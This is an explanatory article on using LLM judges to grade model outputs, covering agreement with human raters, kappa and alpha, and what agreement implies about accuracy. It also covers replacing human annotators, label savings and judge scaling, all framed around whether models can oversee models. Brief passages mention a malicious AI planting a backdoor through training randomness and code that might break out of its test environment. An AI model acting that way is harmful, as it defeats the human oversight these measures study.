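# Agreement Between LLM Judges and Humans as a Measure of Evaluation Competence

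## LLM judges and the claim that evaluation is easier than generation

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades a piece of work, most often another language model's answer. Developers prompt or train it either to score a single response or to choose the better of two. They use LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because open-ended tasks, such as writing a travel blog post, have no answer key that a simple program could check against.

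Researchers usually test an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters and reporting the agreement, the share of items on which the two match. Agreement now matters beyond product testing because some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, hope to have models supervise other models. They argue that this can work because evaluating work is easier than producing it. If they are right, a model might become a useful overseer once it is capable enough. Agreement with humans looks like a convenient way to tell when that has happened, but whether it is suitable depends on what it measures.

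### What a judge takes in and returns

The prompt sets most of an LLM judge's procedure. In the pairwise format of *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the judge receives a user's question and two answers, marked A and B. Its instructions are to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The model writes a short explanation, then gives a verdict of A, B or a tie. In the single-score format, it receives one answer, writes a similar explanation and gives a rating from 1 to 10.

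Pairwise judging scales poorly to a long leaderboard because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scores avoid this problem, and a researcher can still turn them into pairwise verdicts by checking which answer scored higher. But they may miss small differences, and they are likely to shift when the judge model changes. A judge can also work without the elaborate prompt. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, an open model, on 20,000 human votes to output only A, B or tie.

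Either format can include a reference answer, and one of their examples shows why that might help. The question asks for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged $295 correct and showed working that reached the same wrong total. It answered $280 when given only the question. Across ten maths questions, each judged twice with the order of the answers swapped, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. That fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt also included an answer GPT-4 had worked out beforehand.

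The bookshop sum also shows the difference between two kinds of label used to check a judge. A preference label records which response a human rater liked better. A rater might well prefer $295 because it is closer to the correct total. A correctness label is based on a checkable fact, such as whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. Both answers fail by that standard. If the rater prefers $295, a judge that also picks it gets full marks for agreement on this item, even though the sum is wrong.

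### The 2023 agreement result

For their main study, Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing and roleplay to maths and coding. They collected answers from six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. All six are long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it set a pattern for what counts as a validated judge. The raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts. Each judged at least 20 questions, and together they cast around 3,000 votes. They read instructions similar to those in the judge's prompt, and for some maths and reasoning questions they could see a reference solution, so some votes recorded as preferences may have been checks on correctness.

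GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time, and was counted as naming a winner only if it chose the same answer both times. Zheng and colleagues computed agreement in two ways. In the first, they included every vote, treated a tie as a third possible verdict and counted GPT-4's contradictory verdicts as ties. In the second, they included only votes in which both judges named a winner.

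| | Ties counted, first turn | Ties counted, second turn | Ties left out, first turn | Ties left out, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a human | 66% | 66% | 85% | 85% |
| Two humans | 63% | 67% | 81% | 82% |
| Two random judges | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

The headline claim, that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time and so matches the level of agreement between people, uses the figures without ties. In the first turn, excluding ties cuts the comparison between GPT-4 and humans from 1,343 votes to 859, so the 85% agreement leaves out more than a third of the votes, presumably those on the closest calls. Agreement was also higher without ties on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models. On about 3,000 votes, it was 64% with ties and 87% without.

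GPT-4's small lead over the human raters comes partly from how agreement is calculated. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement among them is one third, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge can therefore exceed the humans' agreement with each other by siding with the majority. Zheng and colleagues give this example to warn that the figure for humans may be an underestimate. GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote 85% of the time and individual raters did so 90% of the time (first turn, no ties), although the raters' own votes counted toward that majority.

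The human labels were also open to revision. When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the website showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this to mean that GPT-4 may help people judge better. But the numbers would be the same if fluent explanations swayed people regardless of merit.

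### Leike's argument that evaluation is easier

MT-Bench measures how closely an LLM judge's verdicts match those of human raters. It was not designed to test whether evaluating an answer is easier than generating one. That claim, called the verification asymmetry, comes from alignment research. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued for it at length in 2022 in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*.

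He was addressing a practical problem with how OpenAI trained its models. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the ratings are used to train it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk the following year, Leike (2023) said this method is limited because models take on harder tasks as they improve, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. He proposes that models help people evaluate. A person may be unable to find every bug in a large code base, but can usually confirm a bug that a second model has pointed out. With that assistant, the person can supervise work that they could not supervise alone, including the training of a better assistant, and the process can then be repeated. Leike calls this recursive reward modelling. It works only for tasks that are easier to evaluate than to perform,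 so he needs such tasks to be common.

He starts with formal problems. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in the large class called NP, but most computer scientists believe that many of these problems can't be solved quickly. An online essay, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objects that this proves little about problems in general, because NP is defined as the class whose solutions are easy to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, claims only that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, and gives sudoku as an example.

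Leike also draws on everyday examples. In any sport worth watching, spectators can tell who is ahead and who is playing well, though hardly any of them could play at that level. This is partly a selection effect, since by his own reasoning a game that spectators couldn't follow wouldn't attract them. Comparing two smartphones is also far easier than building a better one. He admits that nutritional supplements are an exception, because buyers would need laboratory equipment to check the contents, and the market is full of poor products. A company can spend only a fraction of an employee's working time on assessing that employee. If such brief assessments provided no signal, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that skipped performance reviews should be outcompeting those that conduct them.

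Leike's last case is academic research, where he uses agreement rates as evidence. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two independent committees. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet the committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions and, he adds, on 94% of decisions about which papers deserved an oral or spotlight presentation, the conference's top ratings. He calls this incredibly high and compares it with the 70–80% agreement among OpenAI's own labelers on users' requests to its models.

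The organisers' own numbers make the comparison look weaker. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Since each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. The committees therefore agreed on 77% of papers, compared with about 65% expected by chance. Labelers choosing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time, so the raw percentages are hard to compare. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this difference in chance agreement.

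Only the 94% agreement rate is above the labelers' range, and chance alone would produce nearly all of it. Counting only the top ratings, the committees would have chosen 29 and 25 papers, with 3 in common. They therefore disagreed on 48 of 882 papers, or 5.4%, close to the 6% implied by Leike's figure. Random selections of the same sizes would disagree on about 5.9%. Beygelzimer and colleagues put the improvement over chance at 3%, while these counts give about 8%. Either way, most of the agreement was on the hundreds of papers that neither committee chose. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the later write-up of the experiment, estimates that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again.

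Leike is still partly right. Twelve hours of reading produced decisions well above chance on the ordinary accept-or-reject question, and many of the split decisions concerned borderline papers. In a follow-up survey, committee members said in 48% of their responses that the paper could have gone either way. But agreement between two committees shows that they apply similar standards, not that those standards pick out good research. Leike partly concedes this by limiting his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

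### Where the asymmetry fails

Leike himself lists tasks where evaluation is harder than generation. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but establishing that a block of binary data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. In the 2023 talk, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures are easier to verify than to produce, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of the secret key can produce it, and Leike agreed. So even within cryptography, whether evaluation is easier depends on the task and on who holds what information.

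Two further exceptions matter more for oversight. The first is inputs built to mislead, which may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. In Leike's example, a malicious AI system plants a backdoor (a hidden behaviour) in a new model by controlling only the randomness used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of the trick would read the training code and miss it. The second is code that a reviewer is not allowed to run because it might contain a trojan or break out of its test environment. Leike thinks it could be easier to rewrite such a program from scratch than to find the flaw without running it.

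Leike treats everyday cases as strong evidence, but not proof, that evaluation is easier than generation in alignment research. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview with Filan, he said that such research is much easier to evaluate than to do, though still not easy, and acknowledged that the field has no ground truth and that its experts disagree about a great deal. Carlsmith adds, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

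The everyday cases are also all about people, but there is now some direct evidence for language models. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. During training, they tested whether each model could state a fact (generation) and whether it could tell a true version from a false one (verification). Verification emerged before generation in all four model families, and at some points it was well above chance while generation was near zero. They then changed the facts and trained the models on the new versions. When asked for an answer, the models gave the new one, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the old and the new. A model can therefore be better at verifying than at generating and still accept false answers.

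That experiment could use correctness labels because every invented fact has a right answer. Davidson and colleagues distinguish such factual gaps from computational gaps, such as the one between checking a solution and finding it, and from aesthetic gaps, such as recognising good prose that one could not write. They note that aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively. Researchers studying it have little except preference labels to rely on.

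### From agreement to a threshold

The verification asymmetry compares two tasks, evaluation and generation. It does not establish how capable a model must be before its judgments are worth relying on. The threshold claim is that oversight by a model becomes workable once the model's evaluation competence passes some level. Evaluation competence means the ability to tell better work from worse, whatever human raters say. Leike argues for the asymmetry but does not propose to find that level by measuring agreement with humans. The chain below is a reconstruction of what someone would have to accept to find it that way.

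1. Agreement with human labels indicates evaluation competence.
2. Evaluation competence rises with the scale of the model.
3. Competence on the tested items carries over to the judgments that oversight needs.

Anyone who accepts all three can run judges of several sizes on the same labelled items, plot agreement against size, and look for the point where the curve reaches the rate at which humans agree with each other. On MT-Bench, whether GPT-4 reached that rate depended on whether ties were counted. It exceeded the human rate in both turns when ties were excluded, but when they were included it did so only in the first turn (66% against 63%) and fell just short in the second (66% against 67%).

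Each statement in the chain can be false even if the other two are true. Agreement does not indicate competence if the judge and the raters share a preference unrelated to quality or make the same mistakes. Items with correctness labels can reveal this, because the raters' judgments can also be checked against the labels. Testing the statement about scale requires comparing models of different sizes on the same items. Even if agreement rose with model size, the larger models might be better at judging work or only better at predicting what raters like.

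To test whether judges' competence carries over to oversight, researchers could take judges that do well on chat answers and score them on the cases that worried Leike, such as misleading inputs and code that nobody may run. MT-Bench cannot provide that test. Zheng and colleagues say that their study "largely neglects safety", and though they expected similar methods to work there with a different prompt, they did not try it. Developers have since used LLM judges for safety. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike describes the best overall measure of alignment that he and his colleagues at Anthropic have, in which one model tries to provoke a second into misbehaving and a separate judge model evaluates the transcript. He calls the measure very imperfect but says it has been useful in deciding what to fix.

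## How agreement is computed and what it implies about accuracy

Percent agreement, which Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, is the simplest agreement statistic. Its weakness is that it counts matches that occur by chance, which are especially common when one label dominates.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose a person labels 95 of 100 responses as safe and 5 as unsafe, as safety data is often skewed this way. A judge that always answers "safe" agrees with the person 95% of the time but misses all 5 unsafe responses.

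Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let A be the observed agreement, and let C be the agreement we would expect if the judge and the person assigned their labels at random while keeping their own label frequencies. Then:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Multiplying the two frequencies for each label and adding the products gives C. The judge labels 100% of the items "safe" and the person labels 95% of them "safe", so the product for that label is 1.00 × 0.95 = 0.95. For "unsafe" it is 0 × 0.05 = 0. C is therefore 0.95, the same as A, which makes kappa 0. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

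A second judge flags ten responses, including four of the five unsafe ones. It makes six false alarms and misses one unsafe response, so its agreement is only 93%. But C falls to 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86, and kappa rises to 0.50. Kappa correctly ranks this judge above the useless first one, even though its percent agreement is lower.

Kappa also depends on the mix of labels. Consider a judge that matches the human label on 90% of safe responses and 90% of unsafe ones. Its percent agreement is 90% whatever the mix, but its kappa is 0.80 if half the responses are unsafe and 0.43 if only 5% are. It is therefore risky to compare kappas from datasets with very different label frequencies.

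Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all raters' pooled labels would differ. With the always-"safe" judge, the pool contains 195 "safe" labels and 5 "unsafe" ones, so two draws differ about 4.9% of the time. The judge and the person differ on nearly the same share of items, 5%, so alpha is −0.02, which is practically zero. Alpha can handle more than two raters and items that some raters skipped. It can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

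Chance correction makes the MT-Bench result look less impressive. If chance agreement is set to the random-judge rates of 50% without ties and 33% with ties, GPT-4's first-turn agreement of 85% without ties becomes 0.70, and its 66% with ties becomes 0.49.

### Scores and rankings

When judges give numerical scores, exact matches are a harsh standard, so researchers often report a rank correlation. Kendall's tau takes every pair of items and checks whether the judge and the human put them in the same order. Without tied scores, it is:

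τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Spearman's correlation first converts each rater's scores to ranks. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks and there are n items, then, again without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Both correlations run from −1 to 1, and neither changes if a judge raises all its scores by the same amount. If a human gives four answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 out of 5, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are 1 even though no answer gets the same score from both. A developer who accepts any answer that scores 3 or more would accept one answer based on the human's scores and three based on the judge's.

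Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, raise this objection to Pearson's correlation, which also ignores a constant gap between raters. They prefer an intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between items with the total variation and counts such a gap as error. Their single-rater formula gives 0.45 for the four answers above.

Agreement also depended on the scale printed in the instructions. The same twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Each group's average scores were highly reliable on every scale, but agreement between the two groups was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale.

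### From agreement to accuracy

All of these statistics compare a judge's verdicts with people's. To estimate the judge's accuracy from them, we also need to know how often the people are right.

The simplest case is a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. Let a be the judge's accuracy and h the human's, and assume for now that their errors are independent, so a human mistake on an item tells us nothing about whether the judge got it wrong too. They agree when both are right. They also agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to pick. So:

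A = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

If the human is right 80% of the time, the formula gives:

| Judge's accuracy | Agreement with the human |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 60% | 56% |

A perfect judge agrees with the humans on only 80% of items, because the humans are wrong on the other 20%. Each 10 points of judge accuracy adds only 6 points of agreement, and would add even fewer if the humans were less accurate. If the humans were right half the time, every judge would agree with them 50% of the time, whatever its accuracy.

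The 80% row also describes a second human rater. Two raters who are each 80% accurate agree on 68% of items. If a judge also agrees with a human at that rate, then on these assumptions it is as accurate as a single rater, who is wrong on one item in five.

We can turn the formula around to estimate the judge's accuracy:

a = (A + h − 1) / (2h − 1)

The trouble is h. Here is what an observed agreement of 74% implies for different values of it:

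| Human accuracy | 75% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied judge accuracy | 98% | 90% | 80% | 74% |

The same agreement rate can result from an almost flawless judge and mediocre raters, or from a mediocre judge and flawless raters. Researchers seldom know which they have, because measuring the raters' accuracy, h, requires correctness labels, and with those they could score the judge directly. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. With 200 items, an agreement of 74% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Estimating the judge's accuracy involves dividing by 2h − 1, which widens the margin to about 10 points when h is 80%.

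We can estimate h, the accuracy of human raters, from how often people agree with each other. Two equally accurate raters with independent errors agree h² + (1 − h)² of the time. On MT-Bench, two humans agreed on 81% of first-turn votes without ties, which would make each of them about 89% accurate. GPT-4's 85% agreement with humans would then make it about 94% accurate. I would not put much weight on either accuracy estimate, since many MT-Bench questions have no single right answer. The calculation also assumes that people's errors are independent. If a confident tone misleads both raters, their agreement raises the accuracy estimate even though both are wrong.

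### When the judge and the raters share mistakes

A judge's errors are probably not independent of the raters' errors. Some items are hard for both judges and raters. Models often share errors with one another, and a judge trained on human votes, like the fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, learns to reproduce those votes even when they were wrong.

In the extreme case, a judge copies every verdict of a human who is right 80% of the time. It agrees with the human 100% of the time but is only 80% accurate. Correcting for chance does not help, because its kappa is 1. A perfect judge would agree with the same human only 80% of the time, so ranking the two judges by agreement would put the less accurate one first.

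More generally, let w be the share of items that the judge and the human both get wrong. Then:

A = a + h − 1 + 2w

Assuming independence means assuming that w = (1 − a)(1 − h). Without that assumption, 74% agreement with an 80%-accurate human is compatible with any judge accuracy from 54%, if the judge shares every human mistake, to 94%, if it shares none. The previous formula's estimate of 90% is near the top of that range. So even when researchers know h, agreement gives only loose bounds on the judge's accuracy unless they also assume something about shared errors.

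The bounds on a judge's accuracy tighten as agreement rises. When the judge and a human disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracies can't differ by more than their rate of disagreement. A judge that agrees 95% of the time with an 80%-accurate human must be between 75% and 85% accurate. Very high agreement therefore shows that the judge is about as accurate as its raters, but it also rules out the judge being much better. That is a problem for Leike's goal of supervising work that people can't reliably evaluate alone.

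### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Developers may only want to know whether they can use the judge in place of one more human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that the usual statistics have no accepted cutoff for deciding this. They propose a test that needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

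The test sets one rater aside and compares that person with the judge, using the remaining raters as the standard. On each item, whichever of the two matches more of the remaining raters gets a point, and both get one if they tie. Suppose three people vote A, A and B, and the judge votes A. If the B voter is set aside, the judge matches both remaining raters and the B voter matches neither, so only the judge gets a point. If one of the A voters is set aside, that voter and the judge each match one of the two remaining raters, so both get a point.

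The researcher averages the points over all the items, then uses a t-test to check whether the judge's average is higher than the rater's average minus a margin. The margin reflects how much cheaper the judge is, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The researcher repeats the test for every rater and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes overall if it succeeds in at least half of them.

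Calderon and colleagues tried six models, all now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed the test with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where GPT-4o with a plain prompt matched the majority label 68% of the time but beat none of the three experts. That failure is weaker evidence than it looks because the MT-Bench sample had only about two ratings per item. Setting one rater aside usually left a single person as the standard, and they consider the test less reliable with two raters.

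Whether a judge passes depends a good deal on the margin. Of four models tested with different margins, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. A judge that passes with the 0.2 margin used for experts may still match the other raters less well than the expert it replaces.

Skewed labels can also help a poor judge pass. In SummEval, a dataset of rated summaries, people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small open model, also gave mostly top scores and passed on consistency, even though its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. The other models gave the top score only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues suggest reweighting the items when labels are this uneven.

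The more basic limit comes from a theorem in the same paper. A judge gets the best possible score by predicting the raters' majority vote for categorical labels and their average for numerical scores. If most raters favor the $295 answer in the bookshop example, the ideal judge does too. The test was built to find a good substitute for a rater, so the ideal judge repeats the mistakes that most raters make.

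A later version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), does not require the same people to label every item. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, a judge passes if alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement, so an alpha of 0.60 could fall to 0.56. The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs when prompted to reason step by step, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets.

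One of those datasets, the image set CIFAR-10H, has correctness labels as well as human ones, so Omar and colleagues could check whether passing was associated with accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But the average person was right 94% of the time, so agreement with people and accuracy could not differ much on this dataset.

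Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when people's agreement with each other has an alpha of at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that minimum. In simulations, a judge that gave random labels began to pass the test once human alpha fell below 0.1.

They also state that the test cannot detect errors that a judge shares with the human raters. They simulated one kind of shared bias, in which the humans and the judge tended to choose the same wrong label when they made a mistake. Judges that were noisier than the humans still passed less than 5% of the time. But the simulation decided separately for each rater which items they would get wrong, so it did not cover a judge that fails on the same items as the human raters.

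### How many labels a judge can save

A developer could try to correct for a judge's errors using a small number of ground-truth labels, which the developer trusts as correct. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) analyzes the limits of this approach. In its setup, each of a model's answers is either right or wrong, and the aim is to estimate the share that are right.

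The correction is necessary because a judge that agrees with the ground truth at a rate of A can still misestimate a model's score by as much as 1 − A in either direction. With 85% agreement, two models would have to be more than 30 points apart before we could be sure of their order. A judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose several models answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those additional correct answers as mistakes, so the best model ends up with the lowest score.

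To remove the bias, the developer has the judge score a large number of answers and gets ground-truth labels for a few of them. The average gap between the true scores and the judge's scores on those few shows how far off the judge is, and the developer adds that gap to the judge's overall average. The estimate is now right on average, but it is still noisy. Dorner and colleagues prove that, however many answers the judge scores, it can make each ground-truth label worth at most this many ordinary ones:

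1 / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. No unbiased method in their setting can do better.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, meaning that the judge agrees with the ground truth at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly. In that case r² can't exceed one half, so no debiasing method can cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half.

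An example shows why. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge is also right about 90 of them. A judge that marked every answer as correct would do equally well, so this level of agreement guarantees nothing. What matters is where the judge's ten mistakes fall:

| Judge's behaviour on 100 answers | Agreement with ground truth | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Marks every answer as correct | 90% | 1,000 |
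| Misses 5 of the 10 failures and wrongly flags 5 good answers | 90% | about 800 |
| Flags all 10 failures and 10 good answers | 90% | about 560 |

The last judge is the most useful because all 80 answers it clears are correct. But only half of the 20 it flags are real failures, and only ground-truth labels can show which ones. A good model fails rarely, and if a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, many of the model's failures will be hard to tell apart from the judge's own errors.

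The reduction in labels needed was often smaller in practice. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A label was worth less than two, and often much less, except when these judges evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, a label was worth almost two for some models but never quite two. Using the probabilities a judge assigned to each answer, rather than a plain verdict, helped somewhat, but a label was still worth less than two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

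These models are also out of date, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are involved. It applies whenever developers use an existing model to judge a better one on a task where judging is about as hard as answering. If judging is easier, the limit is looser. In a more general version of the result for the standard correction method, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters. The theorem is therefore compatible with the verification asymmetry, and shows that a judge saves few labels where the asymmetry is absent.

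Developers can find out which situation they are in only if they have enough ground-truth labels to measure how often the judge accepts bad answers and how often it rejects good ones. Percent agreement combines these two error rates into one number. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead describes a method that uses the judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate, and extends it to judges that are more reliable on some kinds of output than on others.

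## Agreement across model sizes and the search for a threshold

Researchers usually compare judges by size to find out how capable a judge has to be. Size means parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model, which now ranges from under a billion (1B) to a few trillion (T). Developers of open models publish this number, so it is easy to plot. But larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways too, including training data, release date and how long they reason before answering.

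### The forecast in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) plotted an early curve of this kind in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harm. In their method, a model compares two responses using a written principle, and its choices train a preference model, whose scores serve as the reward for further training. This can work only if the first model can tell which response is better, so they began by testing that.

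The researchers used 438 conversations, each ending in two possible replies. They had written 221 of these for earlier work and ranked the replies by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. By then, models could pick the better reply in those conversations well over 90% of the time, so the researchers wrote another 217 harder items, mostly about subtle forms of harm. In some of these, a harmless and useful reply ranked above an evasive one. The researchers' own rankings were the answer key, so a high score meant agreement with the people who designed the method.

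Bai and colleagues had pretrained models of increasing size, up to 52B parameters, answer each item as a multiple-choice question, and compared them with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human preference labels. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, significantly improved the larger models' performance, and averaging over five such attempts improved it slightly more. From these trends, Bai and colleagues forecast that models larger than 52B would be competitive with the preference models.

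The forecast put the crossing point beyond the largest model tested. The threshold was also a machine's score, so reaching it would not by itself show that a judge had matched careful human raters. A year later, Lee and colleagues at Google found the same trend in their work on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where larger versions of PaLM 2 agreed with human preferences more often than smaller ones. These models are now outdated, but the idea that judging improves with size has persisted.

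### Judges from 1B to 405B

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz et al., 2025) compared 54 LLM judges: 43 open models from 1B to 405B parameters and 11 closed models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. The judges and three human experts scored 1,994 answers to questions, many of them about documents such as technical pages and company filings. They gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer, so a judge only had to recognise whether the two texts matched in substance and didn't need to know the right answer itself.

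The experts agreed with one another at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.801. These are the judges' average kappas with the experts in three families of open models:

| Family | Kappa by size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.005 (1B), 0.626 (3B), 0.730 (8B), 0.798 (70B), 0.790 (405B) |
| Gemma 3 | 0.560 (1B), 0.686 (12B), 0.812 (27B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.532 (7B), 0.753 (32B), 0.785 (72B) |

Agreement clearly rises with size among the smaller models, but the pattern is much weaker above about 30B. The 405B Llama scored slightly below the 70B one, and the small Gemma family scored above both. GPT-5-chat, one of the newest models in the study, had a kappa of 0.720, just under that of the 8B Llama.

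Han and colleagues did not simply ask which judges exceeded 0.801. They first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average scores. They then put each judge in a group with the three experts and computed how far its kappa lay from the human average, in standard deviations:

z = (judge's kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

Judges with z above −1 went into the top tier, which held 27 of the 54. The standard deviation in this formula comes from only three pairs of experts, so it is unreliable. It is also very small, because the three pairs agreed at nearly the same rate.

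The smallest model that passes depends heavily on the rule used. Only five judges had a kappa above 0.801, and the smallest of them has 27B parameters. The top tier also includes Mistral NeMo, a 12B model. If the cutoff moves from 1 to 1.5 standard deviations, a 4B Qwen3 model also passes. Han and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size.

### Preferences from 0.8B to 2.8T

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of comparisons, without reference answers. It tested 21 judges, from 0.8B to 2.8T parameters, on 11,765 test pairs drawn from 17 public datasets. About two thirds of the pairs have human preference labels, roughly a tenth have preferences from AI models, and the rest have labels supplied by benchmarks. The reported accuracy is therefore mostly agreement with human preferences.

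The Qwen3.5 family has the longest series of model sizes. Its two largest are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word).

| Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.8B | 47.9% |
| 2B | 2B | 59.3% |
| 4B | 4B | 63.8% |
| 9B | 9B | 66.7% |
| 27B | 27B | 70.8% |
| 122B | 10B | 69.0% |
| 397B | 17B | 69.1% |

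If we sort the seven models by total parameters, accuracy stops rising at 27B and then falls slightly. Sampling error on this many pairs is below one point for each model, so chance alone doesn't explain the drop well. But if we sort them by the parameters they use per token, accuracy rises at every step. The apparent plateau might have more to do with how we measure size than with any limit on larger judges.

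Parameters per token can't be the whole explanation either. Gemma-4-26B uses only 4B per token, yet it scored 69.2%, more than five points above the 4B Qwen model. The 27B Qwen model may also have had an advantage, because Cao and colleagues had screened the collection using its verdicts, keeping only judgments that stayed the same when the responses swapped places.

The largest judge, Kimi K3, with 2.8T parameters, scored highest at 72.7%. A 31B Gemma model scored only about one point lower. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.7T parameters, scored below both at 69.8%.

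The labels may also compress scores at the upper end, because inconsistent preferences limit how high any judge can score. That limit is above 72.7%, though, since a 27B judge fine-tuned on the datasets' own training labels reached 75.7%.

### The Kev ladder and the effect of the question

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested a shorter series of model sizes, the Kev models at 0.8B, 4B and 9B. These are decision models, which return a probability for each option in a single step and write no text, so they are fast and cheap to run. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks: JudgeBench, whose pairs have correctness labels; LLMBar, which covers instruction following; and RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses.

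| Judge | Direct choice | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 42% | 42% |
| Kev-0.8B | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| Kev-4B | 65.2% | 73.5% |
| Kev-9B | 67.3% | 74.4% |

In the direct format, the judge sees all the responses and picks the best. In the checklist format, it sees one response at a time and answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the final answer is correct, and a program averages the results. For Kev-4B, switching to the checklist format added about eight points. Moving from 4B to 9B added two points in the direct format and one in the checklist format.

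The comparison slightly overstates the small judge's ability, because Claude Haiku 5.5, a stronger model from Anthropic, wrote some of the checklist questions for each prompt. On LLMBar the general questions alone gave nearly all the benefit, but on RewardBench 2 most of it came from Haiku's questions. Haiku averages 73.5% on the three benchmarks when it chooses directly. If that score is the threshold, Kev reaches it at 4B with a checklist but falls short without one, even at 9B.

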